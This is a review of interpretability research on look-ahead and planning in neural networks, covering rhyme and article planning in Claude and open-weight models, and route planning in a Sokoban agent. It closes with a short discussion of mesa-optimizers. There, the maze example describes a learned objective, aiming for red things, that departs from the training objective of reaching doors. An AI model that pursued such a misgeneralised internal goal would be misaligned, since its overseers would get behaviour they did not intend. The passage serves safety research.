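Anthropic returned to the couplet with a different method and a later model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of the model they were studying. The first turns an activation into a short text, called an explanation, and the second turns the text back into an activation. They trained the two together to make the reconstructed activation match the original, so the text has to contain much of the information in the activation.

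For Claude Opus 4.6, the explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and suggested endings with "rabbit" and "habit". On its own, this is weak evidence of a plan, because the language model that writes the explanations could infer a likely rhyme from information about the first line. Its training also began with summaries listing what a model would use to predict the following text, which may make it more likely to write about what comes next. The explanations also contain errors. One described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

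Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the plan causally. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and took the difference, Δ. They then added it to the model's activation h at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the push relative to the length of h. Once α reached 0.5, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", and "house", in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

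This result is evidence of forward planning in a later Claude model, but it is less precise than the original experiments. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The edit also replaced the carrots with cheese, which changed the topic as well as the planned word. The line in the published example still begins "His hunger was like a", so the example gives little evidence that the new word shaped the words before it.

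They also tried replacing the activation at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The plan may matter most at a layer they didn't edit, or be spread over several tokens, or their reconstruction may have been too inaccurate. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they made it at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. This supports the original finding without relying on a cross-layer transcoder.

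### How far the result extends

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no feature. The 70% success rate measures how often the model uses a planned word that researchers have inserted, not how often it plans one itself, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

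The published cases are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common those mechanisms are.

Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the most probable next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text. In a graph for a single prompt, error terms make the output match exactly, but the intermediate steps may still differ from the model's own. When the researchers made the same change in such a replacement model and in the original,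 the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in deeper layers. The evidence from the couplet therefore rests mainly on how interventions changed the words the original model wrote. The four steps above are a plausible but incomplete account of how it produced them.

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Other researchers have since looked for planned rhymes in models whose weights are public. After learning to predict text, Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further as an assistant, and Lindsey and colleagues found signs that this stage had formed new features, such as a general one for harmful requests. Such training can include the model's own output, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest may encourage planning. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" could easily come from prediction alone, but the tendency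 to activate them at a line break could have developed or grown stronger later. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how planning emerges during training.

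## Planned words in open-weight language models

Several groups have tested whether planning extends beyond Claude 3.5 Haiku to open-weight models. The simplest test uses the earlier example "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and other concrete nouns. The noun took "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would score 77%, so they counted correct answers separately for each article. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

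When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the small models generally completed the sentence with the expected word in more than 60% of cases, so they often had the right word available. But they failed to use that word one step earlier, when choosing the article.

To find out whether the larger models chose "an" because of "accountant", Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, the tool used in the Haiku experiments, with a separate one for each layer. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the word "is" and either promoted the expected noun directly or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote writing "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

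They then set the planning features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly, and the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in sentences where a model had failed, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model uses the noun only to override it. Zeroing random features occasionally did some damage, but boosting them never helped.

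Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models wrongly wrote "a", they had far fewer planning features active than when they correctly wrote "an". They seem to have learned the connection from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun in time. The 0.6B and 1.7B models had few planning features active in any of the "an" cases.

### Association or planning

Planning features influence the choice of article mostly through other features, such as those that promote "an". An "accountant" feature could also raise the probability of "an" directly, without any planning, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding every other feature at its original value, which leaves only the direct route. Zeroing the planning features then did much less damage, and boosting them lowered the probability of the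 right article as often as it raised it.

A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". The 8B and 14B models always chose the right verb, while the smaller ones mostly failed to write "is". The smaller models could do the arithmetic, since they produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Changing the number features affected the choice of "is" much as changing the noun features had affected the choice of "an".

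Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun that follows, the models had few planning features, and changing them did little. In Chinese, a noun needs a matching measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences and replaced the planning features of one with those of another. The models switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. The direct route alone produced about half of this effect.

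These experiments support the third of the five earlier claims, because a representation of a later word changes the current word. But the two words are very close together, and the sentences almost completely determine the later one.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar effect in 23 models, some with only 1 billion parameters. They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and, near the end of the question, steered the models from one noun towards the other. Steering changed how often the models wrote "a" and "an", as well as the nouns.

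This result is compatible with the failure of the small Qwen-3 models because the two studies used different criteria. Hanna and Ameisen required the right article, while Maar and colleagues counted any shift in the predicted direction and selected questions that at least two of three small models could answer. Maar and colleagues' steering vector is also the average difference between questions answered with "an" and questions answered with "a", so it may contain information about the article itself. It could then change the article directly rather than by changing the planned noun.

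They used the number task to address a related worry. Gemma 3 27B normally answered one question with "are 3". Steering made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they inserted "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". Steering must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb, but the experiment does not show that the number determined the verb.

### Six studies of rhyming couplets

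Rhymes allow a test over a longer distance, because a line of text separates the rhyming words. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. They weakened the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues grouped words into ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". To steer a model from one family to another, they added 1.5 times the average difference in activations between first lines from the two families.

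Ma and Rui patched activations between prompts with different rhymes. Nainani and colleagues applied their planning test, described earlier, to the carrot couplet from the Haiku study.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin tried to replicate the Haiku result in two small models by suppressing features for one rhyme and injecting a feature for another at each token in turn. A later study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), extended these tests to four models and added activation patching in one of them.

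| Study | Models | Intervention | Position | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Replace features for the rhyming sound | End of the first line | The 8B and 14B models switch rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the earlier words do not favour the new rhyme |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from four families, 1B to 32B | Steer towards another rhyme family | Last word of the first line, or the line break | The last word works in every model, the line break mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
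| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families, 0.6B to 70B | Patch from a prompt with another rhyme | Last word of the first line, or the line break | The last word works from about 3B, the line break only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppress features for later words | Tokens before the rhyme word | No planning in the one couplet tested |
| Jacopin, first study | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Suppress one rhyme and inject another | Each token of the prompt | The strong effects occur just before the rhyme word |
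| Jacopin, later study | The same two models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | Suppress and inject, or patch | The line break | The next word may change, but the rhyme does not |

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Nainani and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen report much less planning. The groups disagree partly because they count different things as planning.

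### Changing the word to rhyme with

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "brick", and an experimenter changes the activations at that word to resemble those of "pain". A model that plans might select "rain" immediately and write towards it, while one that improvises might use the altered activations only at the end of the second line, when it selects "rain". Both would produce the new rhyme, so successful steering at the last word of the first line may show only that the model gets the rhyme from that word.

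Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning because their definition requires only that an earlier representation encode some property of the later word. Under that definition, a representation of the sound of "brick" can count as a plan for "trick". When Ma and Rui found that patching the last word worked, they concluded only that the models rely on the rhyme word throughout the second line. In Haiku, the features represented particular words that were not in the prompt, such as "rabbit".

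Hanna and Ameisen's evidence for forward planning in couplets has the same limitation, because they changed features for the sound at the end of the first line. In their analysis, the way the larger Qwen-3 models rhyme is closer to improvisation. The model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for that part of a poem become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Information about the rhyming sound then reaches the current position and promotes words that fit.

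They confirmed this account by changing the features that mark the approaching end of a line. Strengthening these features early made all but the smallest model produce a rhyme more than two words sooner. Weakening them reduced the larger models' rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

Nainani and colleagues' result is compatible with this mechanism. Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", but features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. They tested for features that promote a specific later word, so a representation of the sound alone would not count. The same model could therefore be classified as planning under Maar and colleagues' definition but as improvising under Nainani and colleagues'.

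Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards a single word, "night" or "light", in the two models where steering at the line break worked well. This changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering towards whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop only in larger models.

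### The line break

Intervening at the line break is more informative. The line break has no sound, so any information there about the rhyme must have come from earlier tokens. If intervening there changes the rhyme, the model prepared information before writing the second line and used it later.

Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest models, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first word after it. This advantage grew with model size in the Gemma 3 family, from 11 percentage points at 1B parameters to 38 at 27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, it was clear only in the largest models.

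They then tested whether the models use this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear", and a successful patch from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt produced a line ending in "appear". Patching the line break in Gemma 3 27B redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. In the early layers, only patching the last word worked. Around layer 30 of 62, the effective position shifted to the line break.

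No other model showed this change. When Ma and Rui patched the line break in all layers at once, the new rhyme appeared in 67% of samples from Gemma 3 27B and in at most 7% from any other model. It appeared in only 2% of samples from Llama 3.1 70B, so that model did not appear to use the rhyme information that a probe could decode at the line break.

In Gemma 3 27B, attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked the heads in the relevant layers by how strongly the line break attended to the last word before it. Patching the top three heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of the samples. In a stricter test that changed only the information these five heads received from the last word, patching them redirected 57%, or 90% of the effect of patching the whole line break. Patching random heads redirected no samples.

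These figures come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. At the best layer, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average was 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, and the prompts they list supply the first few words of the second line, so the experiment did not test for backward planning.

Gemma 3 27B can get the rhyme from either the line break or the last word before it. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to just one of these, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. A patch at one source can override the other.

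The position of an effect can be misleading, as Jacopin's experiments show. In Jacopin's first study, injecting "around" into Gemma 2 2B raised the word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when the injection was at the last token of the prompt. Jacopin initially presented this as a replication of the Haiku result because both effects were confined to one position. But the prompt ended immediately before the rhyme word, so an intervention at its last token could simply promote the next word. A revised version of the paper corrects the claim and reports that the line break had no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

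In the later study, Jacopin ended the prompt at a line break and let the models write the whole next line. A word injected at the line break became the first word in 703 of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin had chosen features that promote particular words, so their strong effect on the next word is unsurprising. The models may also have stored a plan in a form that these features didn't capture.

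Activation patching avoids that problem because it replaces everything at the line break. Jacopin patched in the activations from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

This result agrees with those of Maar and colleagues and of Ma and Rui, who found little or no effect at the line break in small models. Jacopin left the last word of the previous line unchanged, so the model could still get the original rhyme from it, either to plan a word in advance or to choose one at the end of the line. The result therefore does not show that Gemma 2 2B improvises. Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation but does not claim to have established it.

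### The regeneration test on one couplet

Maar and colleagues measured backward planning with a regeneration test, in which they removed the rhyme word and checked whether the model could produce it again from the rest of the line.

In one of their examples, the first line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "rain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain" instead. The test then works as follows:

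1. They remove the first line, so the model no longer has a word to rhyme with.
2. They remove the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every" or "And stood for years, enduring sun and".
3. The model writes a new last word without steering.
4. They count how often the new word belongs to the intended rhyme family.

The word "rain" is easy to guess after "sun and". After "enduring every", a word such as "storm" seems much more likely than "trick". The steered line would probably pass because its wording leads to the rhyme, while the original would probably fail.

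Maar and colleagues compared the success rate over many couplets with the average frequency of the other rhyme families, and every model scored above this baseline. The rates for steered lines were close to those for ordinary lines, so steering seems to change the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Scoring above that baseline is a modest requirement. A model would pass if the intended rhyme family appeared in only 10% of regenerated lines and each of the others in 2%.

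The poem's subject could also produce a positive result without any planning. If the first line ends in "night", the second is likely to be about darkness, which may lead to "light". The steered lines partly control for this because their first lines come from a different rhyme family. But lines ending in "night" and "light" may differ in subject from lines ending in "brick" and "trick", and the steering vector could carry that difference too.

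Hanna and Ameisen set a harder test. For the same couplet, it would involve keeping the first line, continuing to steer towards the "rain" rhyme family, and comparing how often the model produces such a rhyme after "enduring sun and" with how often it does so after "enduring every". If the model had written "sun and" to prepare for "rain", the rhyme should be more frequent after "enduring sun and".

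In the Qwen-3 models, the new rhyme was about equally common after the original wording and the steered wording. When Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering but kept the steered wording, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

The two tests can give different results for the same line. Maar and colleagues remove every other reason to choose the rhyme and check whether the wording contains any trace of it. Hanna and Ameisen keep the steering in place, and it may be strong enough to make the model rhyme after either wording. After "enduring every", for instance, the model could write "strain". A small amount of backward planning could therefore show up in the regeneration test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. In their second comparison, the first line was also still present and still favored the original rhyme.

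Neither test measures how early a model begins to prepare for the rhyme. The words "sun and" come immediately before "rain", so a model could retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line, choose a short phrase that fits, and still pass the regeneration test.

Both groups found such mechanisms. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but contribute significantly only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, patching these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and steered wording.

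In some couplets by the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the rhyme word that were active shortly before the model wrote it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before "in the night". When they used such features to steer the openings of children's stories, larger models more often added a fitting phrase, such as "a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had wording adapted to it.

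Preparation can begin earlier. In one of Maar and colleagues' couplets, Gemma 2 9B followed the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" under steering. The two versions differ from the third word, and "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light". Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering the 8B and 14B models changed the second line earlier than random sampling did, but they could not show that the changed words made the new rhyme easier to reach.

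### Model family, size and instruction tuning

The studies give different model sizes at which planning begins, but each size refers to a different ability. Maar and colleagues got positive results from steering and the regeneration test in models as small as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 reliably chose "an" at 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found that the line break influences the rhyme in only one model, which has 27 billion parameters.

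Model size alone does not explain why some models use the line break. Maar and colleagues found this use in Gemma 2 9B, but Ma and Rui did not find it in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Something about the Gemma models' training or design may encourage it, but Ma and Rui do not determine the cause. A model can also rhyme well without using the line break, since it can get the same information from the last word.

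The research tools also make it harder to compare models. In Jacopin's later study, the strength of steering varied by more than six orders of magnitude between transcoders. In two Qwen3 models with matching transcoders, the 0.6B model responded more strongly than the 1.7B model, although both effects were too small to change the text. The evidence that larger models use "an" more reliably is less affected by this problem because it comes directly from the models' output.

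If planning appeared only after instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, it would not be a product of prediction alone. Hanna and Ameisen used tuned models in their main experiments, but they also gave the a/an task to the base versions, which have had only the initial training on text. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" slightly more often when it was correct. On the number task, only the tuned models became reliable at choosing "is", perhaps because their tuning included more mathematics. Hanna and Ameisen did not report feature interventions on the base models, so the evidence for planning in them is behavioural.

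Maar and colleagues provide causal evidence from base models. Steering at the last word changed these models' rhymes, and steering at the line break also did so in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Tuned models generally scored higher on the planning measures, but they also rhymed more often, and all the measures rose with rhyming accuracy. Some of the apparent gain in planning may therefore reflect better rhyming.

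Nainani and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on short programming tasks. Of 60 tasks that the tuned model solved, they could classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. One planning case was a task to sort a list by the second item in each entry. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list because the code would later need the index "1". Suppressing the features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

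The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for both a later "2" that belonged to the correct formula and a later minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

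The comparison is small and somewhat uneven, because it includes only tasks that the tuned model could solve. Still, the minus sign shows that representations of two possible continuations can influence the same choice, though not that the model evaluates those continuations, which search requires.

### Conclusions that survive all the studies

The strongest evidence is for planning over a very short distance. In Qwen-3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, a representation of a coming noun can change the article before it, and the controls make it unlikely that a direct association between the two words explains this effect. Base models can also choose the right article, so instruction tuning does not appear to be necessary. The negative results on rhyme do not contradict this.

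The rhyme studies all found that models with several billion parameters can use information from the end of the first line to choose the last word of the second. In most models tested, that information takes effect at the last word of the first line rather than at the line break, even where probes can read it at both. This is compatible with either planning or late retrieval. The regeneration test favours some preparation before the rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that Qwen-3 does little of it and that it usually covers a short phrase.

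No open-weight model has matched the full Haiku result, in which features for a particular word at the line break changed both the wording and the ending of the next line. Gemma 3 27B comes closest, because interventions at its line break can redirect the rhyme and partly control the choice between "light" and "night". None of these studies applied the regeneration test to lines steered towards a single word. That test would show whether the model also chooses earlier words in the line to lead to that word.

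## Sokoban networks trained by reward

A network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, with rewards for solving levels, is a useful comparison for networks trained by prediction or distillation. Researchers have traced its planning in more detail than that of any chess or language network.

### A puzzle with no way back

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable if that corner is not a target.

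The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Suppose a push puts one box on a target but traps another. The agent gains 1 point immediately but forfeits 11 later, 1 for the trapped box and 10 for the level. Training discounts rewards by 3% for each step of delay, so if the level would have taken another 30 steps, the forfeited points are worth 11 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4.4. An agent that considered only the next reward would make this push, even though it loses more than it gains.

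The training method is model-free reinforcement learning. The network plays many levels, and training makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected. "Model-free" means the network has no simulator in which to try out moves, so any information about their consequences has to be in its weights and activations.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They wanted a general architecture that could learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, with each run called a tick. The network is recurrent, so it keeps its activations from one tick to the next and from one action to the next, and can continue working on an unfinished plan.

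Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. A layer computes the new number for a square mainly from the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. This operation is called a convolution, and each small set of weights is called a kernel.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network until it solved 97.3% of new levels. They then trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either prediction could also be "never".

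The box probe used only each square's own activations and reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions in the second layer. Probes on the raw board scored only about 0.4, even when they were also given the eight neighbouring squares. Scores for the agent's movements were 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer. Probes that predicted the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of routes rather than a list of actions.

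Bush and colleagues decoded this map after every tick to watch plans form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box, but within a few ticks it switched to a longer route. In another, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-level, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route. These are selected examples, mostly from hand-designed levels, so they do not show how often each kind of revision occurs.

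To test whether the plan controls behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel to the activations at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention in the third layer | Probe directions | Random directions |
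|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. Unlike the interventions on Leela, these made the network adopt a plan the researchers had chosen, which is stronger evidence. The test used 200 levels of each type, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

### Extra thinking time

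Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels if it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move. Bush and colleagues found that over five such steps, which provide 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did.

They also designed levels in which the nearest box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With 14 squares, it needed three extra steps to reach that rate, as expected if the agent has to extend a route back from the far end before the route can affect its first move.

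In a related set of 200 levels, the agent solved most with extra time but none without it. Adding probe directions at the corridor's entrance, to represent the agent walking in, let it solve some of these levels without the extra time. This supplied part of the plan, which the network had not yet had time to compute.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network for longer and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Six steps of thinking time raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, but more than 16 steps lowered it slightly.

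This network also learned to take extra steps that gave it more time to compute. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary from FAR.AI, describes a level in which the network paced at the start but took a more direct route if it was given thinking time first.

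Several results suggest that most of this pacing serves to gain computation:

- Plans were worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at the same point in other levels, and they then improved about 60% faster per step.
- Six steps of forced thinking removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could stand still at a lower penalty, standing still replaced many of the steps spent walking in circles.

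### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how the plan works without using probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the longer-trained network and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, directly represent planned movement. A high value in a "box right" channel at a given square means that a box there will be pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps ten to 50, so the network can store two pushes that start from the same square at different times.

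To test this division, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that chosen channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels' values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due to the number of channels. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases.

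The kernels that connect these channels extend the routes. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6, five squares to its right. In an idealized version, the process runs as follows:

1. The network marks "push right" on square 1, because a box is there, and on square 5, because a push from there would put the box on the target.
2. A forward kernel extends the first mark to square 2, where the box would be after one push. A backward kernel extends the second mark to square 4, from which the box would have to come.
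3. Both kernels reach square 3, and the route is complete.

Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the route, weakening it.

In one large level, a route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back towards the junction and weakened the route until the other branch, which led to the box, replaced it. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the route continued through the wall. They repeated this test at points in 512 levels where a planned route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term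 channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

The network selects among competing routes by inhibition. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains. In a level with two equally good routes, one route suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the inhibiting kernels were set to zero, both stayed active.

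These results come close to showing the fourth of the five claims set out earlier, that a network compares several futures. The network represents two routes at once, each with a strength that depends on where it leads, and changing that strength can change which route survives. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not search, because it found neither several plans at once nor a value for each. The later study found both by reading the channels directly, if a route's strength counts as its value.

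It is a crude value, however, because it does not measure the length of the route. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, the network usually finds short routes because they take fewer ticks to connect.

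The account also led to a successful prediction. The network learned on small boards and failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15×15, where its routes faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25×25. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear inhibition between directions.

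Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels, and they do not know how it decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Compared with prediction

| | Sokoban network | Tree transformer | Leela | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do we know the algorithm? | Most of it | Most of it | A few components | Partial accounts of particular prompts |
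| Does it evaluate alternatives? | Yes, crudely | Only by checking for dead ends | Two lines affect the choice, but no comparison has been shown | Several candidate words can be active, but no evaluation has been shown |
| Does more computation help? | Yes, for a few extra steps | Its depth is fixed | Only with an external search | Writing out steps can help |
| Does it face its own errors in training? | Yes | No | No, it learned from stored searches | Not when learning from existing text |

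The Sokoban network has the best evidence for search, and its training also gives the strongest reason to learn it. If the network traps a box, it has to keep playing in the ruined level and collects less reward, so training can penalize the push for its later consequences. Teacher forcing removes this penalty for language models, because they train on fixed text and their predictions don't change what comes next. This also prevents them from learning pacing, since a network can learn to delay an action only if the delay changes what happens next.

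This does not show that reward caused the difference, because the task and the architecture differ too. Sokoban has visible targets, no opponent and rules that involve only neighbouring squares, whereas chess has an opponent and a sentence has no visible target. The Sokoban network's channels have the same layout as the board, so a convolution can easily extend a route by one square. The tree transformer was also given a goal, and it learned to work backwards from that goal when trained only on prediction. Working backwards, which is part of the Sokoban algorithm, therefore does not require reward.

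Leela and the tree transformer could not use extra thinking time however they were trained, because their architectures have no memory that another tick could improve. Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block network without recurrence on Sokoban. In preliminary results, its plans for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent up to about the sixteenth. Adding probe directions to its activations could also steer the network. Recurrence is therefore unnecessary for forming a plan, but this network has the same board-shaped layout and reward training as the recurrent one, so it doesn't show whether either of those is necessary.

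A fairer comparison would train the same recurrent network on the same levels to predict a good solver's moves. If path channels and competing routes also appeared in that network, reward would not be necessary for them. A second version could learn the solver's moves in positions it had reached through its own mistakes, which would separate the effect of seeing those positions from the effect of reward. None of these Sokoban studies ran either experiment.

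## Whether look-ahead makes a network an optimizer

AI risk researchers are interested in look-ahead mainly because it could be part of a learned optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of a learned optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

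The definition of an optimizer concerns what happens inside a system, so good results are not enough to show that a system is one. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle, but only because a person searched for a design that would. Similarly, a network that plays chess well may have been found by a search during training without doing any search itself.

A network's objective matters because it can differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn to aim for doors or for red things, and both aims would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that aims for red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

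### Candidates, evaluation, selection and objective

The definition requires an optimizer to have several candidates, an evaluation of each, a selection that depends on those evaluations, and an objective that the evaluations measure.

| Network | Candidates | Evaluation | Selection | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transformer | One chain up from the goal; a fallback method covers a node's children | Only whether a child is a dead end | The fallback picks the higher-scoring child | The goal node in the input |
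| Leela | Two lines can affect the choice | No evidence that it evaluates where a line ends | First moves compete in the output, but perhaps not whole lines | None found |
| Rhyming models | Several rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Perhaps how well a word fits the sound and topic | One word wins, but no comparison of whole lines shown | A rhyming sound that experimenters can replace |

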